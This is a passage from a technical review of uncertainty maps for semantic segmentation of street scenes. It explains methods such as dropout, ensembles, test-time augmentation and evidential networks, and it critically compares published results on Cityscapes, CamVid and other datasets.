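Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several versions of an image. For street scenes, Kahl and colleagues use four versions: the original and its mirror image, each with and without added noise. The software flips the mirrored outputs back so that all four line up, then compares them pixel by pixel.

Developers commonly include mirrored and noisy copies in the training data, so the network learns to give every version of a familiar image the same labels. If the labels change between versions, the image probably differs from the training images. This reasoning only works for alterations used in training. A network trained without mirrored images might change its labels just because the traffic is on the other side.

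### Evidential networks and feature densities

Two further approaches need only one run. An evidential network replaces the softmax probabilities with an amount of evidence $e_c \geq 0$ for each class. The probabilities and the uncertainty follow from these amounts:

$$S = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (e_c + 1) \qquad\quad p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{S} \qquad\quad u = \frac{C}{S}$$

With two classes and no evidence for either, each has a probability of 50% and the uncertainty is 2/2 = 1. If each class has an evidence value of 49, the probabilities are still 50%, but the uncertainty is only 2/100 = 0.02. The uncertainty value therefore distinguishes a pixel with no evidence for either class from one with strong but conflicting evidence.

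The developer has to train the network with a different loss, which rewards evidence for the annotated class and penalises evidence for the others. Ordinary training images contain few examples for which the network should output zero evidence, so this training does not guarantee low evidence for an unfamiliar object such as a sofa on the road, just as standard training does not guarantee low softmax confidence.

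Feature-density methods leave the segmentation network unchanged. After training, the developer runs the training images through it once more, collects the features of each class and calculates their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how they vary. During the drive, the software measures how far a new pixel's features $z$ lie from the nearest class:

$$d(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (z-\mu_c)}$$

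Early detectors for unknown objects used the Mahalanobis distance, and SAFe's density models follow the same principle. Such a distance can indicate that a surface is unfamiliar, but not whether two known classes are equally plausible, so developers can combine it with the entropy of the softmax output.

These are the requirements of each method, with the numbers of runs from the studies of road scenes:

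| Method | Extra work before use | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin or entropy | None | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout layers during training | 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble | Training of every member | 1 per member, for example 5 |
| Sub-ensemble | Training of several decoders | 1 for the encoder, 1 per decoder |
| Test-time augmentation | None, if training included the same alterations | 4 |
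| Evidential network | New output and loss | 1 |
| Feature density | Fitting of distributions to stored features | 1, plus the distance calculation |

### Two kinds of doubt in one number

With several runs, engineers can try to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Let $p_t$ be a pixel's probabilities in run $t$, $\bar{p}$ their average over $T$ runs, and $H$ the entropy:

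$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

The expected entropy is high if individual runs spread their probability over several classes, which in theory is due to the image, while the mutual information is high if the runs contradict one another, which in theory is due to missing knowledge. In information theory, mutual information here measures how much we would learn about the right weights from the correct label. If all plausible weights lead to the same probabilities, knowing the label doesn't help us choose between them.

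Take four pixels with two classes and two runs each:

| Pixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| D | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Pixels A and B have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore the same predictive entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. This entropy is entirely aleatoric in A and entirely epistemic in B. Pixel A might lie on the edge of the pavement, half on either side, and thousands more training images would not settle its class. Pixel B might belong to a surface that was missing from the training data, so labelled images of that surface could remove the doubt. Most real pixels, like C, have a mixture of both kinds of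 uncertainty.

If D's label is wrong, none of the three measures reveals it. Both runs make the same mistake with the same confidence.

### The first maps, on CamVid

Researchers developed these ideas for road scenes on CamVid. Kendall and colleagues describe their model as the first deep-learning framework for segmentation that also outputs model uncertainty. They first looked for the best place to put dropout in SegNet-Basic, a small network with four encoder and four decoder units:

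| Position of dropout | mIoU, usual single run | mIoU, average of 50 dropout runs | mIoU on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – | 92.7% |
| Before the final classifier | 46.9% | 46.8% | 92.3% |
| After all eight units | 54.2% | 54.0% | 80.6% |
| After the four deepest units | 55.7% | 55.8% | 85.9% |

Without dropout, the network practically memorised the CamVid training frames, scoring 93% on them and 46% on new ones. Dropout in the deepest units raised the test score by 9 points, but almost all of that came from less overfitting, and averaging 50 runs added only 0.1 points. On CamVid, the repeated runs are therefore worth the extra computation mainly for the uncertainty map. On PASCAL VOC, they also raised the accuracy of an existing network called FCN from 62.2% to 65.4%.

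The full-size Bayesian SegNet reached 63.1% on CamVid, compared with 50.2% for the original SegNet. Kendall and colleagues found that the uncertainty maps looked similar wherever they placed the dropout, so its placement affected the labels more than the map.

#### Learned noise for the aleatoric part

Dropout alone was meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, added a way to learn the aleatoric part. Their network outputs two numbers for every class at every pixel: the logit $z$ and a noise level $\sigma$. During training, the software repeatedly adds random noise $\epsilon_t$ to the logits, converts each result into probabilities and averages them. For a pixel with the annotated class $y$, the loss is

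$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(z + \sigma\,\epsilon_t)_y\right)$$

Nobody has to label the noise level, because the loss itself rewards a suitable value. Suppose a pixel has two possible classes, road and pavement, and the logit for road is 2 higher. To keep the example simple, let the noise change this gap to either 5 or −1:

| | Probability of road | Loss if it is road | Loss if it is pavement |
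|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| With noise | 63% | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Noise raises the loss if road is the correct class and lowers it if road is wrong, so it reduces the average loss once more than about 23% of such pixels are pavement. The network therefore learns to predict high noise for the kinds of pixel it often gets wrong, typically those at object borders and on distant objects. Only the logits vary, so the extra computation is negligible.

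To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran Tiramisu, a convolutional network, 50 times with a dropout rate of 20%. On CamVid, mIoU was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with learned noise, 67.2% with dropout sampling and 67.5% with both. They read the larger gain from learned noise as a sign that the data had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But the two gains differ by only 0.2 points on 233 test frames, and retraining the same model can shift its score by that much. CamVid is also an odd example of a large dataset, since it has only 367 training frames, many of them from the same drives.

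A second experiment tests the claim more directly. Kendall and Gal trained on a quarter, half or all of CamVid, then tested on CamVid and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes:

| Training frames | Test images | mIoU | Aleatoric: average entropy | Epistemic: variance of the logits × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
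| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On CamVid, epistemic uncertainty fell by about 30% as the number of training frames quadrupled, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no clear trend. This fits the theory, although most of the epistemic uncertainty remained.

Epistemic uncertainty was almost nine times as high on indoor images, and training on more street scenes did not reduce it. Kendall and Gal therefore restrict their claim to images that resemble the training data and recommend epistemic uncertainty for safety-critical systems. A model trained on a million images from German summers could still have high epistemic uncertainty on images of a snowstorm.

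The aleatoric value also more than doubled on indoor images, even though Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase on unfamiliar ones. Indoor scenes may really be more ambiguous, or a network may be unable to estimate the ambiguity of a type of scene it wasn't trained on.

They found another hint that the two measures overlap. When they removed the most uncertain pixels first, accuracy improved almost identically whichever measure they used to choose the pixels. They suggest that a model with only one measure partly makes up for the missing one.

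### Does the separation work on street scenes?

Kahl and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research for claiming to capture one kind of uncertainty without testing that claim. Testing an aleatoric map requires images labelled by several people, whose disagreements show where the image is ambiguous. Kendall and Gal had only one set of labels per image. Testing an epistemic map requires unfamiliar images and a measure of how well the map separates them from familiar ones. A higher average uncertainty on another dataset doesn't measure this.

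Their framework, ValUES, also divides every method into four components, because a new method can appear better simply because of a weak choice elsewhere in the comparison:

- the segmentation backbone, such as HRNet;
- the prediction model, which produces one or more sets of probabilities, for example by dropout or with an ensemble;
- the uncertainty measure, such as predictive entropy or mutual information, which turns the probabilities into a map;
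- the aggregation strategy, which turns the map into one score for an image or part of it.

Kahl and colleagues then investigated four questions using three kinds of data. In the artificial images, they controlled how blurred the objects were and how much the test objects differed from the training objects. Four doctors labelled each lung scan. For the street scenes, they trained HRNet on GTA5, a dataset of computer-game images, and used Cityscapes as the unfamiliar data.

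| Question | Answer in theory | Artificial images | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric measures find ambiguous areas? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Do epistemic measures find ambiguous areas? | No | No | Often | No |
| Do epistemic measures detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric measures detect unfamiliar images? | No | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partly | Mostly not |

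In the artificial images, the separation was useful when the data contained blur. Without blur, both measures of the ensemble detected unfamiliar objects about equally well, with an AUROC of 94% for expected entropy and 95% for mutual information. When the networks had trained on blurred objects and some familiar test images were also blurred, the AUROC of expected entropy fell to 44%, slightly worse than guessing, while that of mutual information fell only to 85%. The blur raised the expected entropy of familiar images, so this measure no longer separated them from unfamiliar ones. Every street scene contains borders and distant objects, so a vehicle faces the same problem.

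#### From GTA5 to Cityscapes

To create ambiguity in the street scenes, Kahl and colleagues added a second version of each of five classes, including road, pavement and person. They switched a class's label to its second version with a probability of one third, for example from "road" to "road 2". Nothing in the image indicates which label applies, so the best prediction is 67% for the original label and 33% for the second. An ideal aleatoric map would therefore show 0.64 nats across the entire road.

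They compared the maps with the true ambiguity by normalised cross-correlation. It is 1 if both patterns match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if one is high where the other is low. For the second test, they added up each map's values and used the total to tell Cityscapes images from GTA5 images. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Runs | Match with ambiguity: aleatoric map | Match with ambiguity: epistemic map | AUROC for Cityscapes: aleatoric map | AUROC for Cityscapes: epistemic map |
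|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 0.28 | −0.23 | 68% | 51% |
| Ensemble | 5 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 67% | 90% |
| Test-time augmentation | 4 | 0.26 | −0.16 | 67% | 94% |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 55% | 86% |

For the ensemble and test-time augmentation, mutual information was clearly the better sign of unfamiliar images. But dropout's epistemic map did no better than guessing, so the "yes" for street scenes does not apply to dropout, the method that started this line of research on CamVid. Other dropout rates or positions might have done better, since Kahl and colleagues did not search extensively for the best settings.

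The aleatoric maps of the first three methods matched the invented ambiguity poorly because they were brightest at object borders rather than across the whole road. One minus the softmax confidence from a single run scored 0.51, almost twice as high.

The stochastic segmentation network did much better. It learns to produce several complete label maps, each plausible on its own, so the whole road can be labelled "road" in one map and "road 2" in another. But it segmented less accurately. Its Dice score, another measure of overlap, was 65.5% on GTA5, compared with about 72% for the others, and 51.9% on Cityscapes, compared with 58% to 59%.

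Two widely cited medical studies had presented test-time augmentation as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and a third had linked it to epistemic uncertainty. In the same test, its mutual information behaved much like the ensemble's, which supports the epistemic interpretation.

Ensembles were the most robust method across all the uses that Kahl and colleagues tested, such as detecting unfamiliar images and choosing images for labelling. Test-time augmentation was often adequate and needed less computation. The evidence for road scenes comes from a single backbone, heavily downscaled images and the shift from computer-game images to photographs. It doesn't show how well test-time augmentation with four altered copies of an image would reveal fog or an Indian street as unfamiliar.

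### Objections to the two-way split

The equation always adds up, whatever the data. The dispute is about what the two parts mean.

Expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty only on familiar images, a condition that Kahl and colleagues include in their version of the equation. On an unfamiliar image, the entropy of each network's prediction also reflects what the network hasn't learned, which could explain the doubled aleatoric value on Kendall and Gal's indoor scenes. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are therefore least reliable on unfamiliar images, where a vehicle would have the greatest need for them.

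The meaning of each part also depends on what varies between runs. In a stochastic segmentation network, each run produces an alternative label map, so disagreement between runs represents ambiguity in the image. Kahl and colleagues therefore use mutual information to measure aleatoric uncertainty in this network and expected entropy to measure epistemic uncertainty. Two outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interpreted as missing knowledge in an ensemble but as an ambiguous image in this network.

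Mutual information can also be low when the training data doesn't cover a scene. Five networks trained on Cityscapes all learn from the same daytime streets. If they all mistake snow-covered pavement for road, they agree, and the epistemic map stays dark there. Mutual information measures disagreement among the chosen networks, which are only a sample of those that could fit the training data.

Whether doubt can be removed depends on what information the vehicle can get. ACDC's annotators used daytime images to label areas that are black in the night images. For a model that has only the night image, doubt about those areas is aleatoric, and no number of additional night images would remove it, though a lidar measurement might. A distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a post in one frame may be obvious two seconds later.

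For these reasons, an engineer does better to treat the two values as separate measurements and test each for its intended use. Kahl and colleagues ask for evidence both that a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty and that the application benefits from the separation. In their tests on street scenes, mutual information from an ensemble was useful for detecting unfamiliar images, regardless of which kind of uncertainty it is said to measure.

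### What the maps show

The most conspicuous feature of most maps is the bright line around every object, where even annotators disagree.

Distant objects are often bright all over. For a pedestrian 11 pixels wide and 36 tall, a strip two pixels wide inside the outline covers 43% of the area. Distance and partial occlusion also make the object harder to recognise.

Classes that look alike can produce patches of high uncertainty inside objects. Mobiny and colleagues found such patches where CamVid models had to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, and where Cityscapes models had to distinguish cars from lorries. Uncertainty is also higher for rare classes, such as poles and signs, than for road and sky. Kendall and colleagues found that classes that appeared less often in the dataset had higher average uncertainty.

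A bright area that fills a whole surface is a more serious sign. Kendall and Gal show a CamVid frame in which the network fails to recognise the footpath, and the epistemic map is bright there but the aleatoric map is not. An engineer who sees such an area should check whether the training images include that kind of surface or light.

Colours and scales differ between publications. Kendall and colleagues show high uncertainty as dark, the reverse of the usual convention. Kahl and colleagues scale each street-scene map separately, so the brightest pixel looks the same in an easy scene as in a difficult one. Such maps show where each image is most uncertain, but comparing overall uncertainty between images requires the underlying numbers.

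## Do uncertainty maps mark the pixels that are wrong?

An uncertainty map helps a vehicle only if the pixels it marks as uncertain are mostly ones the model has mislabelled. Researchers test a map by comparing it with the model's errors on hand-labelled images. In daylight, maps mark most of the wrong pixels but also many correct ones. In bad weather and at night, the results differ widely between methods.

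### How researchers test a map

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, start from the idea that a confident model should be right, while an uncertain one may be right or wrong. They choose an uncertainty threshold and count four groups: accurate and certain ($n_{ac}$), accurate and uncertain ($n_{au}$), inaccurate and certain ($n_{ic}$), and inaccurate and uncertain ($n_{iu}$). Two measures follow:

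$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac}+n_{ic}} \qquad\quad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic}+n_{iu}}$$

The left measure is the share of confident pixels that are correct, and the right measure is the share of wrong pixels that the map flags as uncertain. Neither includes $n_{au}$, the number of correct pixels that the map flags as uncertain. Precision, the share of flagged pixels that are wrong, does include it.

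All these values depend on the threshold. Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 pixels, and a fairly good map ranks all 1,000 by uncertainty:

| Pixels flagged | Wrong pixels among them | Share of wrong pixels flagged | Share of confident pixels that are right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 95.0% | – |
| 100 | 30 | 60% | 97.8% | 30% |
| 500 | 45 | 90% | 99.0% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% | – | 5% |

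The map is the same in every row. A developer can flag 100% of the wrong pixels by flagging the whole image, so a figure such as "90% of errors flagged" means little unless we also know how much of the image the map flags.

Rejection tests don't require choosing a single threshold. The researcher removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and measures the accuracy of the rest. In the example, accuracy rises from 95% to 97.8% after removing a tenth of the pixels, and to 99.0% after removing half. Removing pixels in random order would leave accuracy at 95%, while a perfect order would raise it to 100% after removing the 50 wrong pixels.

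Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, condense this curve into one number:

$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \sum_{i} s\,\frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}$$

Here $F(q)$ is the accuracy on the fraction $q$ of pixels with the lowest uncertainty, $F_R(q)$ is the same for a random order, and $s$ is the step size. Random uncertainty gives 0. If 95% of the pixels are right, even a perfect order reaches only about 0.05, because accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points. Postels and colleagues therefore divide the result by the value for a perfect order, so the best possible score is 100%. A negative score means that the model is more often wrong where it is more certain.

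AUROC also covers all thresholds. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

An uncertainty map can rank all pixels perfectly even if every uncertainty value is too low. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) point this out in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* and therefore measure calibration as well.

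### Dropout against a single run in 2018

Mukhoti and Gal tested their measures on DeepLabV3+ with the Cityscapes dataset. They compared the plain network with two versions that had four dropout layers in the middle. One version used a fixed dropout rate of 50%, and the other used Concrete dropout, which learns the rates during training.

They scored patches of 4 by 4 pixels because they considered uncertain regions more useful to a vehicle than single pixels. A patch counted as accurate if more than half of its pixels were right. It counted as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded the average over the validation images. They also calculated a combined score, the share of all patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The last column, which they do not report, follows from the other three:

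| Network and measure | Confident patches that are accurate | Inaccurate patches flagged | Combined score | All patches flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, entropy | 95.3% | 70.7% | 65.6% | 38% |
| Dropout, entropy | 98.7% | 89.6% | 78.6% | 29% |
| Concrete dropout, entropy | 99.1% | 91.4% | 80.3% | 26% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.7% | 20% |
| Concrete dropout, mutual information | 96.7% | 70.7% | 85.3% | 19% |

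With entropy as the uncertainty measure, the dropout network detected many more errors than the plain network while flagging less of the image, so a looser threshold does not explain its advantage. Entropy and mutual information are harder to compare, because mutual information missed more errors but also flagged fewer patches.

The combined score is a poor way to judge uncertainty maps for a vehicle. Most patches are accurate, so a map that marked no patches as uncertain would score 90% or more, higher than every method in the table.

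Calibration error couldn't replace these tests. After temperature scaling, the three networks had similar ECEs of 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7%, even though the plain network left nearly three times as many inaccurate patches unflagged.

### Four methods on a SAM2-based model

Landgraf and colleagues applied the same two measures to their SAM2-based model in 2026. They compared the plain model with four methods:

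- Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs and a dropout rate of 20%;
- a sub-ensemble with ten decoders on one shared encoder, of which each training step updated only one;
- test-time augmentation with flipped and rescaled copies of the image;
- an evidential network with separate outputs for labels and evidence, since a single shared output made the segmentation drastically worse.

The experiments used the smallest SAM2 encoder to save computing time, and larger ones reportedly showed the same trends. Every map shows predictive entropy, with the threshold set at each image's median, so it always flags half of the pixels.

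These are the results on normal Cityscapes images. The last column converts the run time into the distance a car covers at 50 km/h:

| Method | mIoU | ECE | Confident pixels that are right | Wrong pixels flagged | Run time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.6% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 76.2% | 59 ms | 0.8 m |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.8% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 203 ms | 2.8 m |
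| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1% | 1.3% | 93.5% | 80.2% | 656 ms | 9.1 m |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4% | 0.7% | 96.9% | 91.7% | 315 ms | 4.4 m |
| Evidential network | 70.8% | 5.0% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 73 ms | 1.0 m |

The sub-ensemble flagged by far the most errors and had the best calibration, but it lost 2 points of mIoU. The evidential network was almost as fast as the plain model, but its uncertainty map flagged barely more errors than random values would.

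Even the sub-ensemble's map would be hard to use at this threshold. If the model mislabels 5% of the image, a map that flags half the image, including every error, has a precision of only 10%, so the planner would have to treat nine correct labels as unreliable for every wrong one.

#### An unexplained number of errors

The table also implies that the models made surprisingly many mistakes. The plain model mislabelled 7.4% of the confident half, or 3.7% of the image. These unflagged errors are 23.8% of all its errors, so it must have mislabelled about 15.5% of the image. The same calculation gives about 19% for the sub-ensemble. Mukhoti and Gal's dropout network, which had a similar mIoU, mislabelled less than 5% of all pixels.

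Landgraf and colleagues don't explain the difference. They ignore void pixels in training but don't say whether they also ignore them when testing the uncertainty map. If void pixels count as errors, the scores partly measure how uncertain the model is where there is no correct label. High uncertainty would still be reasonable there, but the sub-ensemble's 16-point lead over the plain model would be weaker evidence of how well it flags ordinary mistakes, such as pavement labelled as road.

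#### What the run times mean for a vehicle

The sub-ensemble takes longer to run than the plain model, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.6 metres in the extra time. For Monte Carlo dropout, the distance is 8.3 metres. The processing times come from a data-centre graphics processor, so they may be quite different on a vehicle's computer.

Some of the delay depends on the implementation. If the decoders run one after another, the times for one and ten decoders imply about 30 ms for the encoder and 29 ms for each decoder. A sub-ensemble of five would then need about 173 ms, or 2.4 metres of travel, though Landgraf and colleagues did not report how many errors it would flag. Monte Carlo dropout took about eleven times as long as the plain model, which suggests that the whole network ran again for every sample. Where all the dropout layers are near the output, the software could run the encoder once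 and repeat only the last part.

A vehicle could also avoid delaying every decision by acting on the plain model's labels immediately and using the uncertainty map when it arrives. But it could still travel several metres too far before receiving a warning about a wrong label.

#### Rain and fog

Landgraf and colleagues repeated the test on Cityscapes images with the heaviest available synthetic rain and fog, without retraining the models:

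| Method | Rain: mIoU | Rain: ECE | Rain: wrong pixels flagged | Fog: mIoU | Fog: ECE | Fog: wrong pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 46.7% | 5.1% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 3.1% | 80.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 49.0% | 0.8% | 83.9% | 56.5% | 7.5% | 77.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.4% | 5.3% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 5.7% | 81.4% |
| Sub-ensemble | 45.7% | 7.1% | 83.2% | 51.1% | 4.8% | 89.5% |
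| Evidential network | 40.9% | 12.2% | 75.1% | 51.0% | 14.3% | 67.1% |

No method was best in every condition. Test-time augmentation had by far the best calibration in rain but the second-worst in fog, where it also flagged fewer errors than the plain model. The sub-ensemble was clearly the best at flagging errors in fog, but in rain it was only 2 points better than the plain model and slightly worse than test-time augmentation. On indoor scenes from NYUv2, the plain model flagged the largest share of errors, although Landgraf and colleagues advise caution about this result because all the models segmented these scenes poorly.

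A manufacturer who chose test-time augmentation based on rain tests would therefore have a worse warning signal in fog than with no extra method. The evidential network is the only method these results rule out fairly clearly, because it had the lowest mIoU, the worst calibration and the fewest flagged errors on all three sets of street scenes.

### How far plain entropy gets

Some and Namboodiri studied whether a user can predict a network's errors from the image and the output alone. They used networks that other researchers had already trained and left them unchanged. Since many errors lie along the outlines of objects, they first tried an ordinary edge filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness. It predicted errors poorly because the networks labelled most edges correctly, particularly those within an object, and because the filter missed wrong pixels in the middle of a surface.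 Entropy matched the errors much better.

They then limited how much of each image the entropy map could flag. These are averages over the Cityscapes validation images for SegFormer, OneFormer and DRN, an older convolutional network:

| Network | Limit | Pixels flagged | Wrong pixels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 5% | 4.9% | 64.0% | 36.7% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 10% | 9.4% | 83.0% | 26.0% |
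| SegFormer-B5 | 15% | 12.1% | 88.7% | 22.0% |
| DRN | 10% | 9.8% | 73.6% | 35.0% |
| OneFormer | 10% | 8.6% | 74.2% | 24.1% |

Entropy therefore catches most of the errors while flagging less than a tenth of the image, and it needs only one run of the model. However, about three quarters of the pixels that SegFormer's map flags at the 10% limit are correct. That may be acceptable if the flagged pixels form thin lines around objects, but it would be a problem if they covered the lane ahead.

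The 9% of the image marked by SegFormer's uncertainty map contained a larger share of the errors than the 50% marked by Landgraf and colleagues' plain model. The models differ, but this gap is another reason to suspect that the two studies count errors differently.

Repeated runs helped only in some cases. SegFormer's AUROC was 92.3% with a single run and 92.4% with ten dropout runs, but 94.6% when Some and Namboodiri averaged its outputs for five image sizes. Dropout had helped much more in Mukhoti and Gal's experiment, perhaps because they added strong dropout in the middle of the network and trained with it, while Some and Namboodiri used the dropout layers the networks already had.

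Measures of disagreement between the runs did worse than entropy. Mutual information, for example, gave SegFormer an AUROC of 90.9% with five image sizes. This is probably because many errors lie in ambiguous areas, where the runs may still agree. Kahl and colleagues had found mutual information more useful for a different task, recognising unfamiliar images.

#### From Cityscapes to a dark street

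Some and Namboodiri conclude that entropy still identifies errors well when conditions change, but their results on 50 night images from Dark Zurich support this only weakly. Because a fixed limit makes little sense when much of the image is wrong, they set a threshold for each image automatically, trying evenly spaced values and taking the one at which the flagged area changes the most.

| Network, trained on Cityscapes | Pixels flagged | Wrong pixels flagged | Precision | All pixels that are wrong (calculated) | AUROC |
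|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN, single run | 77.2% | 81.2% | 69.5% | about 66% | 60.6% |
| OneFormer, single run | 42.8% | 60.2% | 39.6% | about 28% | 59.5% |
| OneFormer, five image sizes | 49.8% | 77.1% | 43.7% | about 28% | 70.1% |

DRN's uncertainty map flagged 81% of the mislabelled pixels, but it also flagged 77% of the whole image. A random map that flagged as many pixels would have found 77% of the errors, with a precision of about 66%. The figures are high mainly because DRN mislabelled about two thirds of the pixels at night, when its mIoU was 7.4%.

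OneFormer had an mIoU of 37.5%, and its map was somewhat more informative, especially with five image sizes. Even so, its single-run AUROC fell from 85.7% on Cityscapes to 59.5% on these images, where it made more errors, and that is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Artificial noise had a similar effect. As Some and Namboodiri increased the noise in four steps, AUROC fell from 93.4% to 62.1% for DRN and from 86.0% to 75.4% for OneFormer. A strong result in daylight therefore does not carry over to poorly recorded images.

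### Ensembles, dropout and low sun

Gustafsson and colleagues compared full ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout under a different domain shift. They trained DeepLabV3 on 2,975 computer-generated street scenes from Synscapes and tested it on the Cityscapes validation images. For a fair comparison, both methods used the same number of outputs per image, from 1 to 16. They trained 26 networks and drew eight different ensembles of each size from them, so that the result would not depend on one lucky combination.

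The rejection test compared the order of pixels by entropy with the best possible order. It measured the remaining error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, rather than by counting wrong labels. Ensembles and dropout both improved with more outputs, but ensembles generally improved faster. The ensembles' calibration error fell sharply at first and then levelled off, as they went from clearly overconfident to slightly too cautious. Dropout remained somewhat overconfident.

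Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the advantage of ensembles to their random starting weights, which are likely to lead each member to a different solution, while dropout varies a single solution. They concede that careful tuning of dropout might close the gap in individual tasks, but recommend ensembles as the standard choice. To reduce computation, they suggest exploring ensembles whose members share their early layers, as in a sub-ensemble.

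#### Methods that need only one run

Postels and colleagues tested whether three faster methods can replace repeated runs. DDU and MIR are feature-density methods. SNGP replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model designed to become less certain the further features are from the training data.

The first test used Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The second used the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from drives with the sun directly overhead. The test images then showed the sun sinking to 5 degrees below the horizon, as well as rain of four strengths. Every result is an average of five training runs:

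| Method | Damaged Cityscapes: AUROC | Damaged Cityscapes: rejection score | Simulated sun and rain: AUROC | Simulated sun and rain: rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single run | 81.5% | 73.7% | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.6% | 78.5% | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| Ensemble | 83.5% | 75.1% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 75.9% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| MIR | 72.9% | 56.4% | 74.4% | 61.9% |
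| DDU | 73.1% | 54.2% | 46.7% | −3.8% |

In the simulator, DDU gave a wrong pixel a higher uncertainty than a correct one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. A planner that used this map to discard labels would have discarded slightly more good ones than if it had chosen at random.

The reason is that features contain information about a scene that has nothing to do with whether a label is right. In low sun, asphalt has an unusual colour and long shadows cross it, so its features are unfamiliar even where the network correctly labels it as road. Postels and colleagues consider this an inherent problem of such methods and advise against using feature distances alone to judge whether a label is correct. Similar methods are among the best at finding unknown objects, so a vehicle may need separate maps for the two tasks.

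Postels and colleagues also state that SNGP consistently beats plain entropy. It does on the damaged images, but in the simulator the two are nearly level, with entropy marginally ahead on both measures. The ensemble's lead in the simulator is also less than one point of AUROC, and its rejection score is slightly lower, so repeated runs barely improved results under simulated sun and rain.

The results combine all sun positions and rain strengths, so they cannot show how reliable a map is in low sun alone. The networks were also weak by today's standards. The model used to compute entropy had an mIoU of 42.2% on undamaged simulator images.

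#### A wider comparison in 2026

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) extends the comparison to a more modern model, Mask2Former, with three encoders, including DINOv2. Smith and Ferrie trained the model on either Cityscapes or VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes, and tested each version on both datasets. Their 39 configurations include a single run, dropout, test-time augmentation, predictions from earlier video frames, and combinations of these.

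Smith and Ferrie tested three uses of uncertainty: finding images with many errors, recognising images that contain an unknown object, and calibration. A single run was adequate for some of these. Repeated outputs brought significant improvements under the right conditions, but those are hard to predict because the results varied strongly between datasets and encoders. Combining several methods was most promising for calibration but did not beat simpler alternatives for the other two uses. Using predictions from earlier frames, as Huang and colleagues had done on CamVid, helped in specific configurations but was often not worth the computing time.

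In the error test, Smith and Ferrie ranked whole images, so their study does not directly test whether a map marks the right pixels. It does strengthen the case against choosing a method from a single published ranking. The earlier studies disagreed about dropout, as one would expect if the result depends on the network and the data.

### Border pixels and missed objects

Like IoU, all the pixel-level tests weight errors equally, although some errors matter far more to a vehicle than others. Labelling an entire pedestrian as road is much more serious than drawing her outline two pixels off. If she is 1.75 metres tall and covers 360 pixels from head to foot, a two-pixel error is about one centimetre. If she covers only 36 pixels, it is still only about ten centimetres. Annotators also disagree along such borders, so some of these outline errors may not be errors at all.

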